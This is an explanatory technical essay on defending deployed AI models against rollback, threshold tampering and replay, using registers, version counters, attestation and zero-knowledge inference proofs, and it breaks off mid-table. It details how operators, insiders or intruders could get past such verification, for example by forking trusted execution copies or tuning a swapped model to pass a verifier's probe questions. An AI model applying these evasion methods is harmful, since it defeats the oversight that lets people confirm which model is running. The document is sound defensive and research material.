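# Binding deployed AI models to registered hashes, thresholds and time windows to prevent rollback

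## Model versions, thresholds and the attacks on them

In computer security, rollback is the replacement of the current version of a program or stored state with an earlier one. Deployed AI models are vulnerable to it, like any other software. Many models also act only when a score reaches a set threshold, and someone can change that threshold without touching the model. One defence is to bind the model, so that each decision comes with evidence tying it to a particular version, threshold and limited period of time. Whoever relies on the decision can check the evidence and refuse anything that doesn't match.

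None of these attacks requires new attack code. The old version is genuine software that its developer built, tested and approved, and a copy may still be on the same disk as the new one.

The operator is the party that runs the deployed model. The verifier is the party or program that checks evidence about the model before relying on its output. They may be in the same building, such as a motion sensor and the door controller that checks it, or they may have opposed interests, such as a bank and its regulator.

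### What a deployed model consists of

"The model" usually means several things that can change separately. It includes the weights, which are the numbers that training produced, and the code that loads and runs them. It may also include adapters, small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour while the main weights stay the same. A system that can decline to decide also has a threshold, the score a model's output must reach before the system acts on it. British police face-search software, for example, uses a threshold to determine when to report a possible match. The model also has settings, such as the system prompt, the standing instructions that a language model receives before each user's request.

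For hosted services, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, also count retrieval components, tools, safety filters, hardware and routing as part of the configuration, because any of them may change the evaluated behaviour. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, have identical weights and differ only in their safeguards, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair.

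A product name specifies very little of this. Ristea and Mavroudis repeatedly sent one fixed prompt to OpenAI's interface from 11 March to 10 May 2026 and recorded the identifier that OpenAI returns for the configuration behind each answer. They collected 69,600 of these under six model names, and every name had more than one different identifier. The most stable name, a dated snapshot that is supposed to refer to a fixed version, had 37. OpenAI doesn't publish exactly what the identifier covers, so these results don't prove that the weights changed. An outside party therefore can't use the name or the identifier to establish which system answered.

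### Hashes, signatures and the register

A hash can identify a model more precisely than a name does. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string. Changing even one byte of the file changes the string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same string. The model hash is the string computed from the model's stored bytes. It identifies those bytes but does not show whether the model is any good. A hash of only the main weights stays the same when someone swaps the adapter, so it helps to give each part its own hash. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes storage organised this way, so that after an update only the changed components need to be checked again.

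A digital signature is a value that the holder of a private key computes from a file and that anyone can check with the matching public key. It shows that the key holder approved those bytes, but not that they still approve them. This makes rollback possible, because last year's model still passes the check with its original signature.

A commitment is a published value that binds its owner to particular data, such as model weights, without revealing the data. The owner can later prove things about the data but can't replace it undetected.

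Attestation is signed or provable evidence of which software, model and settings are running. It usually relies on measurements, which are hashes that hardware or trusted software records as each component loads. Because old attestations remain well-formed, a verifier often sends a nonce, a random number used once, and accepts only an answer that incorporates it. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) reports a small experiment in which software hashed the outcome of an AI agent's action, combined the hash with a nonce, and had a security chip sign the result together with the machine's recorded state. An attacker could not substitute another outcome without invalidating the signed report. The experiment used a stand-in for the model's hash and a synthetic outcome, so it tests little beyond the mechanics of the binding.

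Verifiers check model hashes and thresholds against the register, which is the list of those currently approved for use. Whoever controls the register is the registrar. A hash identifies which model ran, but a verifier needs the register to establish whether that model is still approved.

### Coverage and selective risk

Thresholds matter because of abstention, the system's refusal to decide when the model's confidence is below the threshold. An abstention typically sends the case to a person. Two quantities describe what a given threshold does. Take N test cases with known answers and a threshold t. Let n(t) be the number of cases whose confidence is at least t, and w(t) the number of those that the model gets wrong. Then

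C(t) = n(t) / N

R(t) = w(t) / n(t)

C is coverage, the share of cases the system decides. R is selective risk, the error rate among those cases, and it is undefined if the system decides nothing. This is the simplest version, in which every error counts equally. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) gives the general formula, with a loss for each case, and describes R as the chance of a "silent" failure, a wrong answer that the system let through.

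Suppose a model handles ten cases with these confidences:

0.97, 0.94, 0.91, 0.88, 0.82 (wrong), 0.74, 0.66 (wrong), 0.61 (wrong), 0.55, 0.52 (wrong)

At t = 0.80 the system decides five cases and gets one wrong, so C is 50% and R is 20%. When t is lowered to 0.60, it decides eight cases and gets three wrong, so C rises to 80% and R to 37.5%.

Now suppose the threshold is back at 0.80, but the system serves an older model. This model gives the same answers, except that every score below 0.80 is 0.20 too high. The 0.74 becomes 0.94, the 0.66 becomes 0.86, and the 0.61 becomes 0.81, so all three pass. The last two cases rise only to 0.75 and 0.72 and are still rejected. The system accepts the same eight cases as before, with the same three errors, and anyone who inspects the threshold will find it correct.

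| Model served | Threshold | Cases decided | Wrong | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.80 | 5 | 1 | 50% | 20% |
| Current | 0.60 | 8 | 3 | 80% | 37.5% |
| Older, overconfident | 0.80 | 8 | 3 | 80% | 37.5% |
| Older, overconfident | 0.60 | 10 | 4 | 100% | 40% |

"Looser" can mean a lower threshold or an older, overconfident model, and a check that binds only one of them leaves the other open to attack. Both need binding because a threshold is chosen for a particular model. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) describes the usual procedure, which is to run the trained model on held-out data and set the threshold at the percentile of its confidence scores that yields the desired coverage. A threshold of 0.80 chosen this way may not yield the same coverage on another model.

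A lower threshold doesn't always mean a higher error rate. In the ten cases above, moving t from 0.80 to 0.70 lets in one more case, a correct one, and R drops from 20% to about 17%. *Calibrated Selective Classification* (2022) says only that rejecting more cases "can" lower the risk. A lower threshold can never reduce the number of cases the system decides. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025), a study of how institutions can abuse abstention, however, writes the rule in terms of uncertainty, so that the system answers when the number is below the threshold. Under that convention a higher threshold is looser, so a register that records only "0.80", without the direction of the comparison, is ambiguous.

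Real models differ in this way between versions. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini declined to answer 1% of the time and was wrong 75% of the time. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% of the time and was wrong 26% of the time. The older model therefore had coverage of 99% and selective risk of about 76%, compared with 48% and about 54% for the newer one. Yet the older model answered slightly more questions correctly, 24% against 22%, so someone who looked only at accuracy could mistake a rollback for an improvement.

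### Three attacks

In a model rollback attack, the attacker serves an earlier version of the model in place of the approved one. Threshold tampering changes the score at which the system acts. Replay presents an old approval, valid when it was issued, as if it were current. *ZK-SenseLM* (Akgul, Eplik and colleagues, 2025), a design for recognising human activity from Wi-Fi signals, aims to stop all three.

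Checking the model hash and the threshold does not prevent replay. An attacker might record yesterday's "allow" for a door, with all its evidence, and submit it again tonight. Or an operator might obtain an attestation while the approved model is running, switch to another model, and keep presenting the attestation. In both cases the hash and threshold are correct, but the evidence is out of date. The evidence therefore also needs freshness, meaning that it describes the present state and not an earlier one. A time window limits how long an approval is valid, but an attacker can still reuse the approval within the window unless a nonce or something similar ties it to a single request.

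Some rollbacks are legitimate. Ristea and Mavroudis recount that in April 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o unusually agreeable, and the company withdrew the update within four days. A system that forbids all rollbacks would have blocked this repair, so the rule must instead require the registrar's approval for each one.

### Who would do it

An outsider may get access to the machine by breaking into a server over the network or by physically reaching a device, such as a sensor on a wall. They want a particular decision, like opening a door or approving a payment. An old model can help them get it, especially if its blind spots are now public. They can't sign a new model, but they can restore an old one that is already signed.

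*Who Audits the Auditor?* (2026), a paper on fraud detection, considers an intruder who takes over the server that runs the model and alters predictions before they are recorded. It suggests putting the model hash on a blockchain and having the server include the hash in each response and sign it. The paper concedes that a compromised server could still run a different model, but expects a detectable discrepancy if the attacker can't forge the registered hash. That seems optimistic, because the intruder can copy the registered hash into every response and, if the server's signing key is on the captured machine, sign the responses too. The reported hash is evidence of which model ran only if something outside the intruder's control produces it.

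An insider is an employee or contractor with legitimate access. They may want to clear a backlog or do someone a favour, or they may find the new version a nuisance. Their changes look like maintenance because restoring a previous release and editing a configuration file are ordinary tasks. An insider who can also write to the register can make the change look approved.

The operator is the hardest attacker to stop because it controls the machine, the logs and usually the staff. It stands to gain mostly by saving money. In the ten-case example, going from five automatic decisions to eight leaves human reviewers with two cases instead of five. An older model may also be cheaper to run. Testing from outside won't reliably catch such changes. Ristea and Mavroudis describe a provider that changes its configuration and tunes the new one to give the expected answers to the questions a verifier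 is likely to ask.

Operators can also have reasons to make the threshold stricter. Rabanser and colleagues imagine a lender that wants to turn away certain applicants without refusing them. It makes the model "uncertain" about them and sends them into a long manual review. The stricter setting causes the harm here, so a verifier should reject any threshold above or below the registered one.

### Language models

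For language models, the corresponding measure is how often the system refuses harmful requests, and there is usually no single threshold to inspect. An older version may refuse less often. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports a test with 61 malicious coding requests, each run ten times, in which the new model refused 92.37% and its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, refused 76.60%. Going back to Sonnet 4.6 would roughly triple the share of these requests that gets through. But the two models were level, at about 85%, on harmful tasks that involve operating a computer, and a newer version is sometimes less strict. Anthropic found that, without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 gave harmless responses to 94.67% of harmful requests, compared with 96.94% for the earlier Fable 5. Adding the company's own system prompt raised Fable 5.1 to 99.53%, a bigger difference than the one between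 versions. What gets through also depends on safety filters, which Anthropic describes as separate AI systems that detect potential misuse and stop the main model from responding. A less sensitive filter lets more through without changing the main model's hash. In August 2026 the company retrained Fable 5's biology filter to block fewer innocent questions, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that about 85% fewer biology requests were diverted to a weaker model as a result. That change was deliberate and announced, and the older filter was the stricter one.

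## Version counters and expiry dates in software updates and secure hardware, from 2008

Rollback was a problem for Linux distributions long before it was one for AI models. Many distributions signed their software, but a valid signature did not guarantee that a file was safe to install, because the file could be an old version with known flaws.

### Old packages with valid signatures

Linux users install programs through a package manager, which often downloads them from a mirror, a copy of the distribution's repository that an outside organisation hosts. In *A Look In the Mirror*, Cappos, Samuel and colleagues (2008) studied ten package managers and found that a malicious mirror could exploit every one. They also invented a hosting company with a fictitious administrator, rented a server for $200 a month and applied to host mirrors for five distributions, all of which accepted.

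The assumed attacker has no signing key but has old packages and knows of security holes in some of them. In a replay attack, the mirror serves an outdated list of packages whose signature is still valid, and the user installs a version with a known hole. In a freeze attack, the mirror keeps serving the list that the user already has, so no updates appear. Most of the ten package managers refused to replace an installed program with an older version, so replay attacks on them worked only when the user was installing a program for the first time. All ten were vulnerable to freeze attacks.

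The harm an attacker could do depended on what the distribution signed. If each package had its own signed description, an attacker's mirror could combine old versions from different dates. Signing a single file listing the hashes of everything forced the mirror to serve the whole repository as it stood on one day. Cappos and colleagues recorded 13 days of requests to their mirror of the CentOS distribution and assumed that the attacker could exploit 25 old package versions. They estimated that about 900 machines would be compromised with separate signatures and fewer than 500 with the single file. Both figures are upper bounds, because the researchers could not tell from the log whether someone was installing a program or updating it.

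APT, the package manager of Debian and Ubuntu, already used the single signed file. The file had a date, but APT never checked that a new file's date was later than the last one's. In *Re* (2008), a reply on Debian's mailing list, one developer recalled that people had discussed replay when they added signing to APT, and that it wasn't clear how signing would prevent it. Ulen reported the flaw to Ubuntu in *Package managers vulnerable to replay and endless data attacks*, and Ubuntu has since released a fix.

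Cappos and colleagues recommended that the package manager refuse any list older than the last one it accepted, which stops replay, and any list past its expiry date, which limits how long a freeze can last. The distribution can practically re-sign often because it only has to sign one small file each time.

### Version numbers with expiry dates

These findings led to The Update Framework, a specification for secure software updates begun in late 2009. It divides signing among four roles. The targets role signs lists of available files and their hashes, and the snapshot role signs the current version numbers of those lists. The timestamp role signs a small file that identifies the current snapshot. The root role signs the list of keys that the other roles use. Every signed file has a version number and an expiry date.

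A client that looks for an update goes through these steps:

1. It records the time, so that nothing expires halfway through.
2. It fetches any newer root files one version at a time, and checks that both the old keys and the new ones signed each of them.
3. It fetches the timestamp file, and rejects it if its version is lower than the stored one or its expiry date has passed.
4. It fetches the snapshot that the timestamp file identifies, and rejects it if any list has a lower version than before or has disappeared.
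5. It fetches the list of files, checks it against the snapshot, downloads the file it wants and compares the hash.

An attacker can still hold a client at an old list, but only until the list expires. Short expiry times require frequent signing, so the timestamp key sits on a connected machine that signs automatically. The keys that approve files stay offline, so a thief who steals only the timestamp key can't approve a new file. Sigstore is a project that makes signing tools for open-source software. Its post *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls this regular re-signing by far the most controversial part of the framework, because it addresses "a pretty narrow threat model". That objection may be fair for a laptop that updates itself, but it is less convincing for a deployed AI model, whose operator may save money by never receiving the update.

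The version check depends on the client's record of what software has been available. The Update Framework defines a rollback as software older than what is in that record. A newly installed client has no record, so it will accept any old list that has not yet expired. The expiry check depends on the client's clock, but many users' clocks are wrong, and the specification leaves this as an open question.

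An attacker who obtains signing keys can also exploit the version rule through a fast-forward attack. They publish a list with a very high version number, so clients treat every later genuine update as a rollback. To recover, the repository replaces its timestamp and snapshot keys. Clients that see the new keys delete their stored version numbers, which means the holders of the root keys can authorise a return to a lower version.

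### A stored minimum version

Android phones apply a similar rule each time they start. Android's *Use Verified Boot* describes how an attacker with temporary control of a phone can install an older version of Android with a known security hole, restart into it, and use the hole to take over permanently. A secure update process doesn't prevent this because the attacker bypasses it.

Each signed system image therefore contains a number called a rollback index, and the phone keeps its own copy in storage where it can detect tampering by the operating system. As Android specifies the check, the phone starts an image only if

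rollback_index[n] ≥ stored_rollback_index[n] for every n,

where n runs over the separately numbered parts of the system. Suppose a phone holds two complete systems, the current one with indexes 42 and 101 and an update with 43 and 103. While the stored values are 42 and 101, either system can start. Once the update has run successfully, the phone raises the stored values to 43 and 103, and from then on it refuses the older system. If the phone raised them any earlier, a faulty update could leave it with nothing it was allowed to run.

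Developers raise the index when they fix a security flaw, so two releases can share an index, and a phone can move back and forth between them. The phone stores the lowest index it will accept, which may be lower than the latest release's. A user can reset the stored indexes to zero by unlocking the phone, which requires physical confirmation on the device and erases the user's data. Android's *9.10. Device Integrity*, part of the rules for compatible devices, requires rollback protection.

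In August 2024 the security researcher Alon Leviev demonstrated that an attacker could take over the Windows update process and restore old versions of critical components, according to SecurityWeek's *Windows Update Flaws Allow Undetectable Downgrade Attacks*. SecurityWeek reported that Microsoft needed long testing because it had so many old files to block. CERT.dk's *CVE-2024-21302 (GCVE-0-2024-21302)* (2024) records that Microsoft completed its mitigations for one of the flaws only in July 2025.

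### A hash has no order

A verifier can tell from their hashes that two models differ, but not which is newer. To reject an old model, the verifier also needs a version number or a list of currently allowed hashes.

A version number is compact and lets the verifier reject every earlier release, including those it has no record of. The registrar has to sign it together with the hash, or an attacker could attach a new number to an old model. The threshold belongs in the same signed entry, because its value doesn't show when the registrar approved it. A threshold of 0.80 could be older or newer than one of 0.60. In The Update Framework, a file's entry can already include extra information like this, which the framework signs but does not interpret.

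Version numbers are awkward when the newest release is the bad one, as with the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew. To go back, the registrar has to reissue the old weights under a higher number. With a list of allowed hashes, the registrar can remove one entry and restore another. An Android phone can report a single hash that covers all its signed boot data, which an outside party can check against a list of hashes of known good systems. *Trust Management as a Service* (Gregor, Ozga and colleagues, 2020) describes PALÆMON, a system that gives encryption keys only to programs whose hashes are listed in a policy. If the maintainers of a shared component remove a version with a security hole from their list, every application that imports the list stops accepting that version.

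But a list is also a file, so an attacker can present last month's copy. The list therefore needs its own version number or expiry date, and the verifier must again remember the highest number it has seen.

### Counters for saved state

An operator who wants to cheat may own the machine that holds this memory. A trusted execution environment is a processor feature that isolates a program from the machine's owner and signs reports about it. The isolation covers the program only while it runs, and its memory is lost when it stops, so it must save anything it needs later to the owner's disk. The program encrypts this saved state and adds an authentication code, which prevents the owner from reading or editing it. However, the owner can still replace the current file with an older one that passes all the same checks.

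*ROLLBACCINE* (Chu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that allows ten password guesses and saves the number of attempts to a file. The owner can keep guessing indefinitely by crashing the program, restoring the file from before the last guess, and restarting the program. A protected verifier that saves the highest register version it has received has the same weakness.

The usual defence is a monotonic counter, a protected counter that can go up but never down. Brandenburger, Lorenz and colleagues (2017), in *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory*, describe how it works. Say the counter stands at 7. To save its state, the program

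1. increments the counter to 8,
2. puts the number 8 into the state, then encrypts and authenticates the whole, and
3. writes the result to disk.

When the program restarts, it loads the file, reads the counter and compares the counter with the number in the file. The owner can't change the number in the file without the program's key, and can't lower the counter. A crash between the first and third steps causes a problem.

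| What happened | Counter | Number in the file |
|---|---|---|
| Normal restart | 8 | 8 |
| Owner restored the previous file | 8 | 7 |
| Power failed after the increment, before the write | 8 | 7 |

The last two rows are identical, so the program has to accuse an honest operator or let a dishonest one through. Writing the file first doesn't remove the problem, because a crash between the two steps leaves 8 in the file and 7 on the counter. CRISP writes the file first, and Hartono, Brito and Fetzer (2024) acknowledge that the program refuses to start after such a crash. Other designs make the two steps succeed or fail together. According to Brandenburger and colleagues, these need either modified hardware or a procedure that repeats the interrupted operation, which works only if the operation always gives the same result. A language model that picks its words partly at random would not meet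 that condition unless the program also saved the random choices.

Hardware counters are slow to increment, and some wear out. Hartono and colleagues list 80 to 250 milliseconds per increment for counters in Intel's SGX, a widely used trusted execution environment, and a lifetime of about 1.05 million increments. At one increment per second, such a counter would wear out in about 12 days. A counter in a protected area of ordinary flash storage takes about 20 milliseconds per increment and lasts for more than four billion increments. A counter that numbered every decision would reach these limits quickly. They matter less for a counter that tracks versions of a model register, because it increments only when the registrar changes the register.

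CRISP reduces the number of increments by combining many writes into one. This gives the owner up to about 40 milliseconds in which they could undo recent writes, so the program can request confirmation before it releases anything that depends on them. PALÆMON, by Gregor and colleagues, goes further by counting only starts and shutdowns. It increments the counter when it starts and updates the number in its database only when it shuts down properly, so after a crash the two numbers disagree and it will not restart. The designers accept this because they expect well-maintained servers and a replacement ready to take over.

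### Two running copies

A counter exposes an out-of-date file, but it doesn't stop the owner from starting the program twice from the same current file. Both copies read 8 from the file and 8 from the counter, so both pass the check. The owner can then give a register update to one copy, withhold it from the other, and send selected customers to the copy that still accepts the old model. Brandenburger and colleagues call this a forking attack.

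PALÆMON checks for a second running copy at startup. Incrementing the counter should produce exactly one more than the number in the database, and a higher result means that another copy is already running. The check works only while both copies use the same counter. A counter normally belongs to one machine, but cloud services constantly move programs between machines. Vasileaidis, Schunter and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management*, treat cloning during such a move as a separate threat and tie each running program to a single system identifier to prevent it.

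Brandenburger and colleagues propose Lightweight Collective Memory (LCM), a system in which each of the program's clients keeps a small record of what it has seen and sends it with its requests. Once the server has shown two clients different histories, it can never show either client the other's later operations without one of them noticing. But the server can keep the two histories separate indefinitely, in which case the clients can discover the difference only by communicating through another channel. The clients must also trust one another, which is reasonable for branches of one bank but much less so for competing companies that rent the same model.

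ROTE moves the counter from one machine to a group of servers. Nimble and Rollbaccine keep copies of the state on other machines. With Nimble, developers have to identify the data that needs protection and change their program accordingly. Rollbaccine works underneath the file system and needs no changes to the program. Programs already mark the disk writes that must survive a crash. Rollbaccine copies the marked writes to a backup machine before the program continues, and copies the rest in the background.

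| Remedy | Whom its users must trust | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Counter in one machine | The hardware maker | About 20 to 250 ms per increment; some counters wear out |
| LCM | The hardware maker and the other clients | 2% to 28% lower throughput than the same protected program without it |
| ROTE | The hardware maker and enough of the servers in the group | 1 to 3 ms per increment with four servers |
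| Nimble | The hardware maker, with copies surviving elsewhere | Changes to the program; much slower than Rollbaccine when writes are frequent |
| Rollbaccine | The hardware maker, with a backup surviving | Backup machines; at most 19% overhead in most tests |

Rollbaccine did far worse on a simulated mail server that constantly forces data to disk, losing 71% of its throughput. Chu and colleagues measured it as 208 times faster than Nimble on write-heavy work, but Nimble's approach is weakest on that kind of work. None of the five helps if someone breaks the trusted hardware.

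### Detection and recovery

Chu and colleagues also separate two goals that earlier work often conflated. A program has rollback detection if it always notices a rollback. It will never run on old data, but it may have lost the current data and be unable to continue, in which case the attack causes an outage instead. A program has rollback resistance if, after the attack, it always recovers to a state that it could have reached after an ordinary crash. Counters provide only detection. Resistance also requires a surviving copy of the data, which is why Nimble and Rollbaccine store data on other machines.

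Rollback resistance doesn't make a badly written program safe. If the password program never forces its count of guesses to disk, an attacker can crash it before the count is saved. The disk then holds what an ordinary crash would have left, and the attacker gets another guess without rolling anything back.

When a model verifier detects an old copy of the register, the door stays shut or the payments stop until someone intervenes. Recovery should be easier than with a database, because the register is small and the registrar has the original. The verifier can request the current copy instead of maintaining backups. An attacker who controls the network can block the request, but this only prolongs the outage.

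### Signed models

Model publishers have now adopted the signatures that Linux distributions were using in 2008. The best-known format is OpenSSF Model Signing, from the Open Source Security Foundation. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* explains that the company has used it since March 2025 for every model it publishes in its own catalogue. The publisher leaves the model's files as they are and supplies a separate bundle with three parts:

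- a manifest that lists every file with its hash, including the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer, which splits text into the units that the model processes;
- optional metadata, such as a version or the training configuration;
- a digital signature over the whole bundle.

Someone who swaps the tokenizer or edits the configuration therefore breaks the signature, just as someone who alters the weights does.

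Nothing in the bundle, as NVIDIA describes it, makes an old model expire. The manifest consists of hashes, which don't show which model is newer. The version number in the metadata is optional, and NVIDIA's instructions include no step that compares it with the newest release or with a number stored earlier. The signature remains valid for as long as the verifier accepts the key. The publisher's certificate may have an expiry date, but this applies to the key and would affect every model signed with it, new or old.

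Suppose a user asks for version 1.0.5 of a model, and a compromised download site supplies an earlier version with that version's own signature. The verification command takes the model's location, the signature and the certificate, but not the requested version, so it would report success. APT had the same gap in 2008, though its signed file at least contained a date.

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a broader check, a gate that every model must pass before an organisation trains, fine-tunes or deploys it. The gate checks signed claims about the model's data, code, security scans and tests. Each claim is tied to the model's hash, so nobody can transfer it to another model. The claims include a name and version but no expiry date or minimum version, so this gate would also accept an old release whose claims were all true, unless the organisation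 added its own rule.

A registrar could use the existing signed metadata of The Update Framework to list each bundle's hash and registered threshold, and let the list expire every day or every week. The old bundle's signature would still be valid, but the old model would no longer be on the current list. However, this check happens when the operator downloads the model, so an operator who has passed it can still answer the next request with a different model.

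## Proofs that an answer came from committed weights, from 2022

A check at download doesn't cover later requests, so a customer needs evidence about each answer. A customer who had the approved weights could rerun the model and compare the answers, but operators usually keep their weights secret because training them is expensive. A zero-knowledge proof can provide the evidence without revealing the weights, because it proves that a statement about hidden data is true and reveals nothing else about the data. The operator publishes a commitment to the approved weights, then proves with each answer that those weights produce it.

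Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) also covers interference by parties other than the operator. A routing service might secretly substitute another model to save money, or an attacker might tamper with the text on its way to the user.

### Commit, prove and verify

Kang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2022) worked out such a scheme for image classifiers in *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs*. Here f is the model's structure, w the hidden weights, x the input and y the output.

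1. Commit: the operator computes a commitment C to w and publishes it.
2. Receive: the customer sends x.
3. Compute: the operator runs the model to get y = f(x; w) and keeps the intermediate results.
4. Prove: the operator produces a proof that it knows weights w that match C and satisfy y = f(x; w).
5. Verify: the customer checks the proof against C, x and y, and rejects the answer if the check fails.

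An operator that runs older weights and gets a different answer can't produce a valid proof for that answer, because the older weights don't match the commitment C. If both versions give the same answer, the operator can run the older model and then prove the answer with the approved one. This doesn't harm the customer, and it saves the operator no computation, because the proof requires running the approved model anyway.

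A regulator can check the proof without the operator's help, even months later. The input can stay hidden from the regulator too if someone publishes a commitment to it.

### Turning a model into equations

Proof systems work on equations between whole numbers, so the operator's software first has to rewrite the model in that form. Take a single artificial neuron that multiplies its inputs, 4 and 5, by its weights, 3 and −2, adds the results, and replaces a negative total with zero. The equations are

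a = 3 × 4

b = −2 × 5

c = a + b

(c, d) is a row of the table

where the table lists each possible total next to the correct output: (−1, 0), (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 2) and so on. The operator fills in a = 12, b = −10, c = 2 and d = 2. Kang and colleagues use tables like this for steps that additions and multiplications can't easily express.

A large model produces billions of these equations. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, describe sumcheck, the usual way to avoid checking them one by one. Suppose the operator claims that 1,024 terms add up to a certain total. In each round the verifier sends a random number, and the operator replies with a short formula that halves the number of terms still in question. After ten rounds the claim depends on a value at a single random point, which the operator can prove from its commitments. A false total has only a tiny chance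 of passing. The operator usually derives the random numbers by hashing everything it has sent so far, which removes the need for a live exchange.

AI chips mostly use floating-point numbers, which are very expensive to imitate in these equations. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, points out another problem: floating-point results vary with the software routine and with how many requests the server processes together. Proof systems therefore round the model to fixed precision. Kang and colleagues store each weight as an 8-bit whole number q and recover its value as

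(q − z) × s

where z is a fixed offset and s a scale. They also replace s with a simple fraction. If q is 150, z is 128 and s is 0.0498, the weight is 1.0956, and with 1/20 in place of s it becomes 1.1.

Sable's arithmetic also wraps around to zero after 2,130,706,432, so it treats 2,130,706,434 as 1. To stop an operator from exploiting this to prove a false calculation, Solberg adds checks that keep both sides of every equation within range.

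Rounding changes the model's answers. When Solberg rounded Qwen2.5-32B, an open language model with about 32 billion weights, the rounded model's most likely next token (a word or piece of a word) matched the original's at only 86.3% of positions. Many of the mismatches may be harmless, since several words often fit. Rounded versions of two other models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic. But the rounded model has a different hash from the original, so the registrar has to list the rounded version, with a threshold chosen for it.

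### Two ways to tie the proof to the weights

The proof also has to show that the weights in the equations are the committed ones. Otherwise, an operator could use a weight of 4 instead of 3 in the neuron above, get an output of 6, and still satisfy every equation.

One way to prove that an answer came from the committed weights is to recompute their hash inside the proof. The software adds the hash function to the proof's equations, feeds in the weights, and requires the result to equal the published hash. Kang and colleagues did this with Poseidon, a hash function designed for proofs. SHA-256, the common choice for ordinary files, requires a great many equations because it shuffles individual bits.

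The alternative is a commitment that the proof system can check with its own arithmetic. Lycklama, Viand and colleagues (2024), in *Artemis*, treat the weights as the coefficients of a polynomial:

w(X) = w₀ + w₁X + w₂X² + …

The operator first fixes the weights it will use in the proof. The verifier then picks a random number β. The proof's equations compute w(β) from those weights, and the operator separately proves what the published commitment gives at β. The two values must match.

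Suppose the committed weights are 3, 1 and 2, but the operator uses 3, 2 and 2. At β = 5, the committed polynomial gives 3 + 5 + 50 = 58 and the other gives 63, so the verifier rejects the proof. Two different polynomials with n coefficients can agree at no more than n − 1 points. With 81 million weights and roughly 10⁷⁶ possible values of β, an accidental match is practically impossible. But β must be chosen after the operator has fixed the weights it uses. If the operator knew in advance that β would be 5, it could use the weights 8, 0 and 2, which also give 58.

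Each published value of w(β) would leak a little about the weights, and someone who collected enough of them could work out the whole model. Artemis prevents this by adding a fresh random number to each value. Anthropic's FlashProve, released in November 2026, instead replaces the commitment periodically. According to Solberg, one commitment lasts for at most 688,127 batches. At 24 requests a batch, that is about 16.5 million requests. Each replacement is an opportunity to swap the model, so the registrar needs proof that the new commitment contains the same weights.

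### What it costs to check a hash inside a proof

The late-2026 revision of *Artemis* compares these approaches on six models. The time without a check is how long it takes to prove that the model ran correctly with some set of weights, not necessarily the committed ones. The other columns give the total proving time as a multiple of that baseline.

| Model | Weights | Time without a check | SHA-256 | Poseidon | Artemis |
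|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier | 8,000 | 2.89 s | 26.6× | 18.5× | 1.07× |
| ResNet-18 | 280,000 | 55.3 s | 20.9× | 3.79× | 1.04× |
| MobileNet | 3.5 million | 1,071 s | Out of memory | 3.29× | 1.02× |
| VGG-16 | 15 million | 459 s | Out of memory | 11.7× | 1.05× |
| Diffusion | 19.5 million | 4,433 s | Out of memory | 3.90× | 1.02× |
| GPT-2 | 81 million | 3,964 s | Out of memory | Out of memory | 1.08× |

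In the two proof systems Lycklama and colleagues tested, SHA-256 made proving take 18 to 27 times as much computation on the two smallest models and wouldn't run on the rest. Poseidon failed on GPT-2 even with 4 terabytes of memory. Its overhead is largest when a model has many weights but does little calculation with each. Artemis needs only about one multiplication and one addition per weight, and it added at most 8% to the computation.

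LegoSNARK, an older method, was slightly faster, adding no more than 5% to proving time. But it works only with proof systems that in practice need a trusted setup, in which someone generates secret numbers and must then destroy them, because anyone who kept them could forge proofs. Artemis also works without a trusted setup, but in that case it increased proving time by up to 14%, and checking a GPT-2 proof took 35.2 seconds instead of 8.5.

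The amount of computation these proofs need affects how a registrar should write the register. If the register lists only SHA-256 hashes, every proved decision has to include a SHA-256 calculation over the entire model, which is impractical for large models. The registrar can list a commitment beside the file hash, but then someone has to confirm that both belong to the same weights. Anyone can do this for public weights by recomputing both. For secret weights, either the registrar has to see the weights once, or the operator has to prove the match at registration, which takes a lot of computation but only happens once. Both options take much less computation than proving the hash at every decision.

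### Proving whole models

Kang and colleagues were the first to prove the outputs of a model that classifies full-resolution photographs. Their version of MobileNet v2 had the right label among its top five predictions 79% of the time, and a verifier could check a proof in 10 seconds.

Language models followed within two years. Xia and colleagues report that zkLLM (2024) took 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) took about 22 seconds for a much smaller model, GPT-2, without a graphics processor. The time depends heavily on the length of the text and on the machine. *zkComposer* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026) reports that zkGPT took 147.7 seconds on 64 tokens with a 192-core computer, about 1,560 times as long as the same computer took to generate the model's response. zkComposer splits the proof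 into linked parts that run in parallel and together still cover the whole model, which made proving up to 6.84 times faster.

A language model makes one pass for each token in its reply, but zkLLM and zkGPT prove only a single pass. DeepProve covers the entire reply, and Xia and colleagues report speeds of up to 174 tokens a minute with GPT-2.

The systems of September to November 2026 handle far larger models, with different compromises.

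| System | Model | Proving time | Proof size | What it covers | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion parameters | 803 s for 2,048 tokens | Under 200 kB | Every step of one pass | Yes |
| Sampled Layerwise Proofs (September 2026) | Llama-2-70B | 1,259 s | 4.34 MiB | 5 of 163 parts of the model | No |
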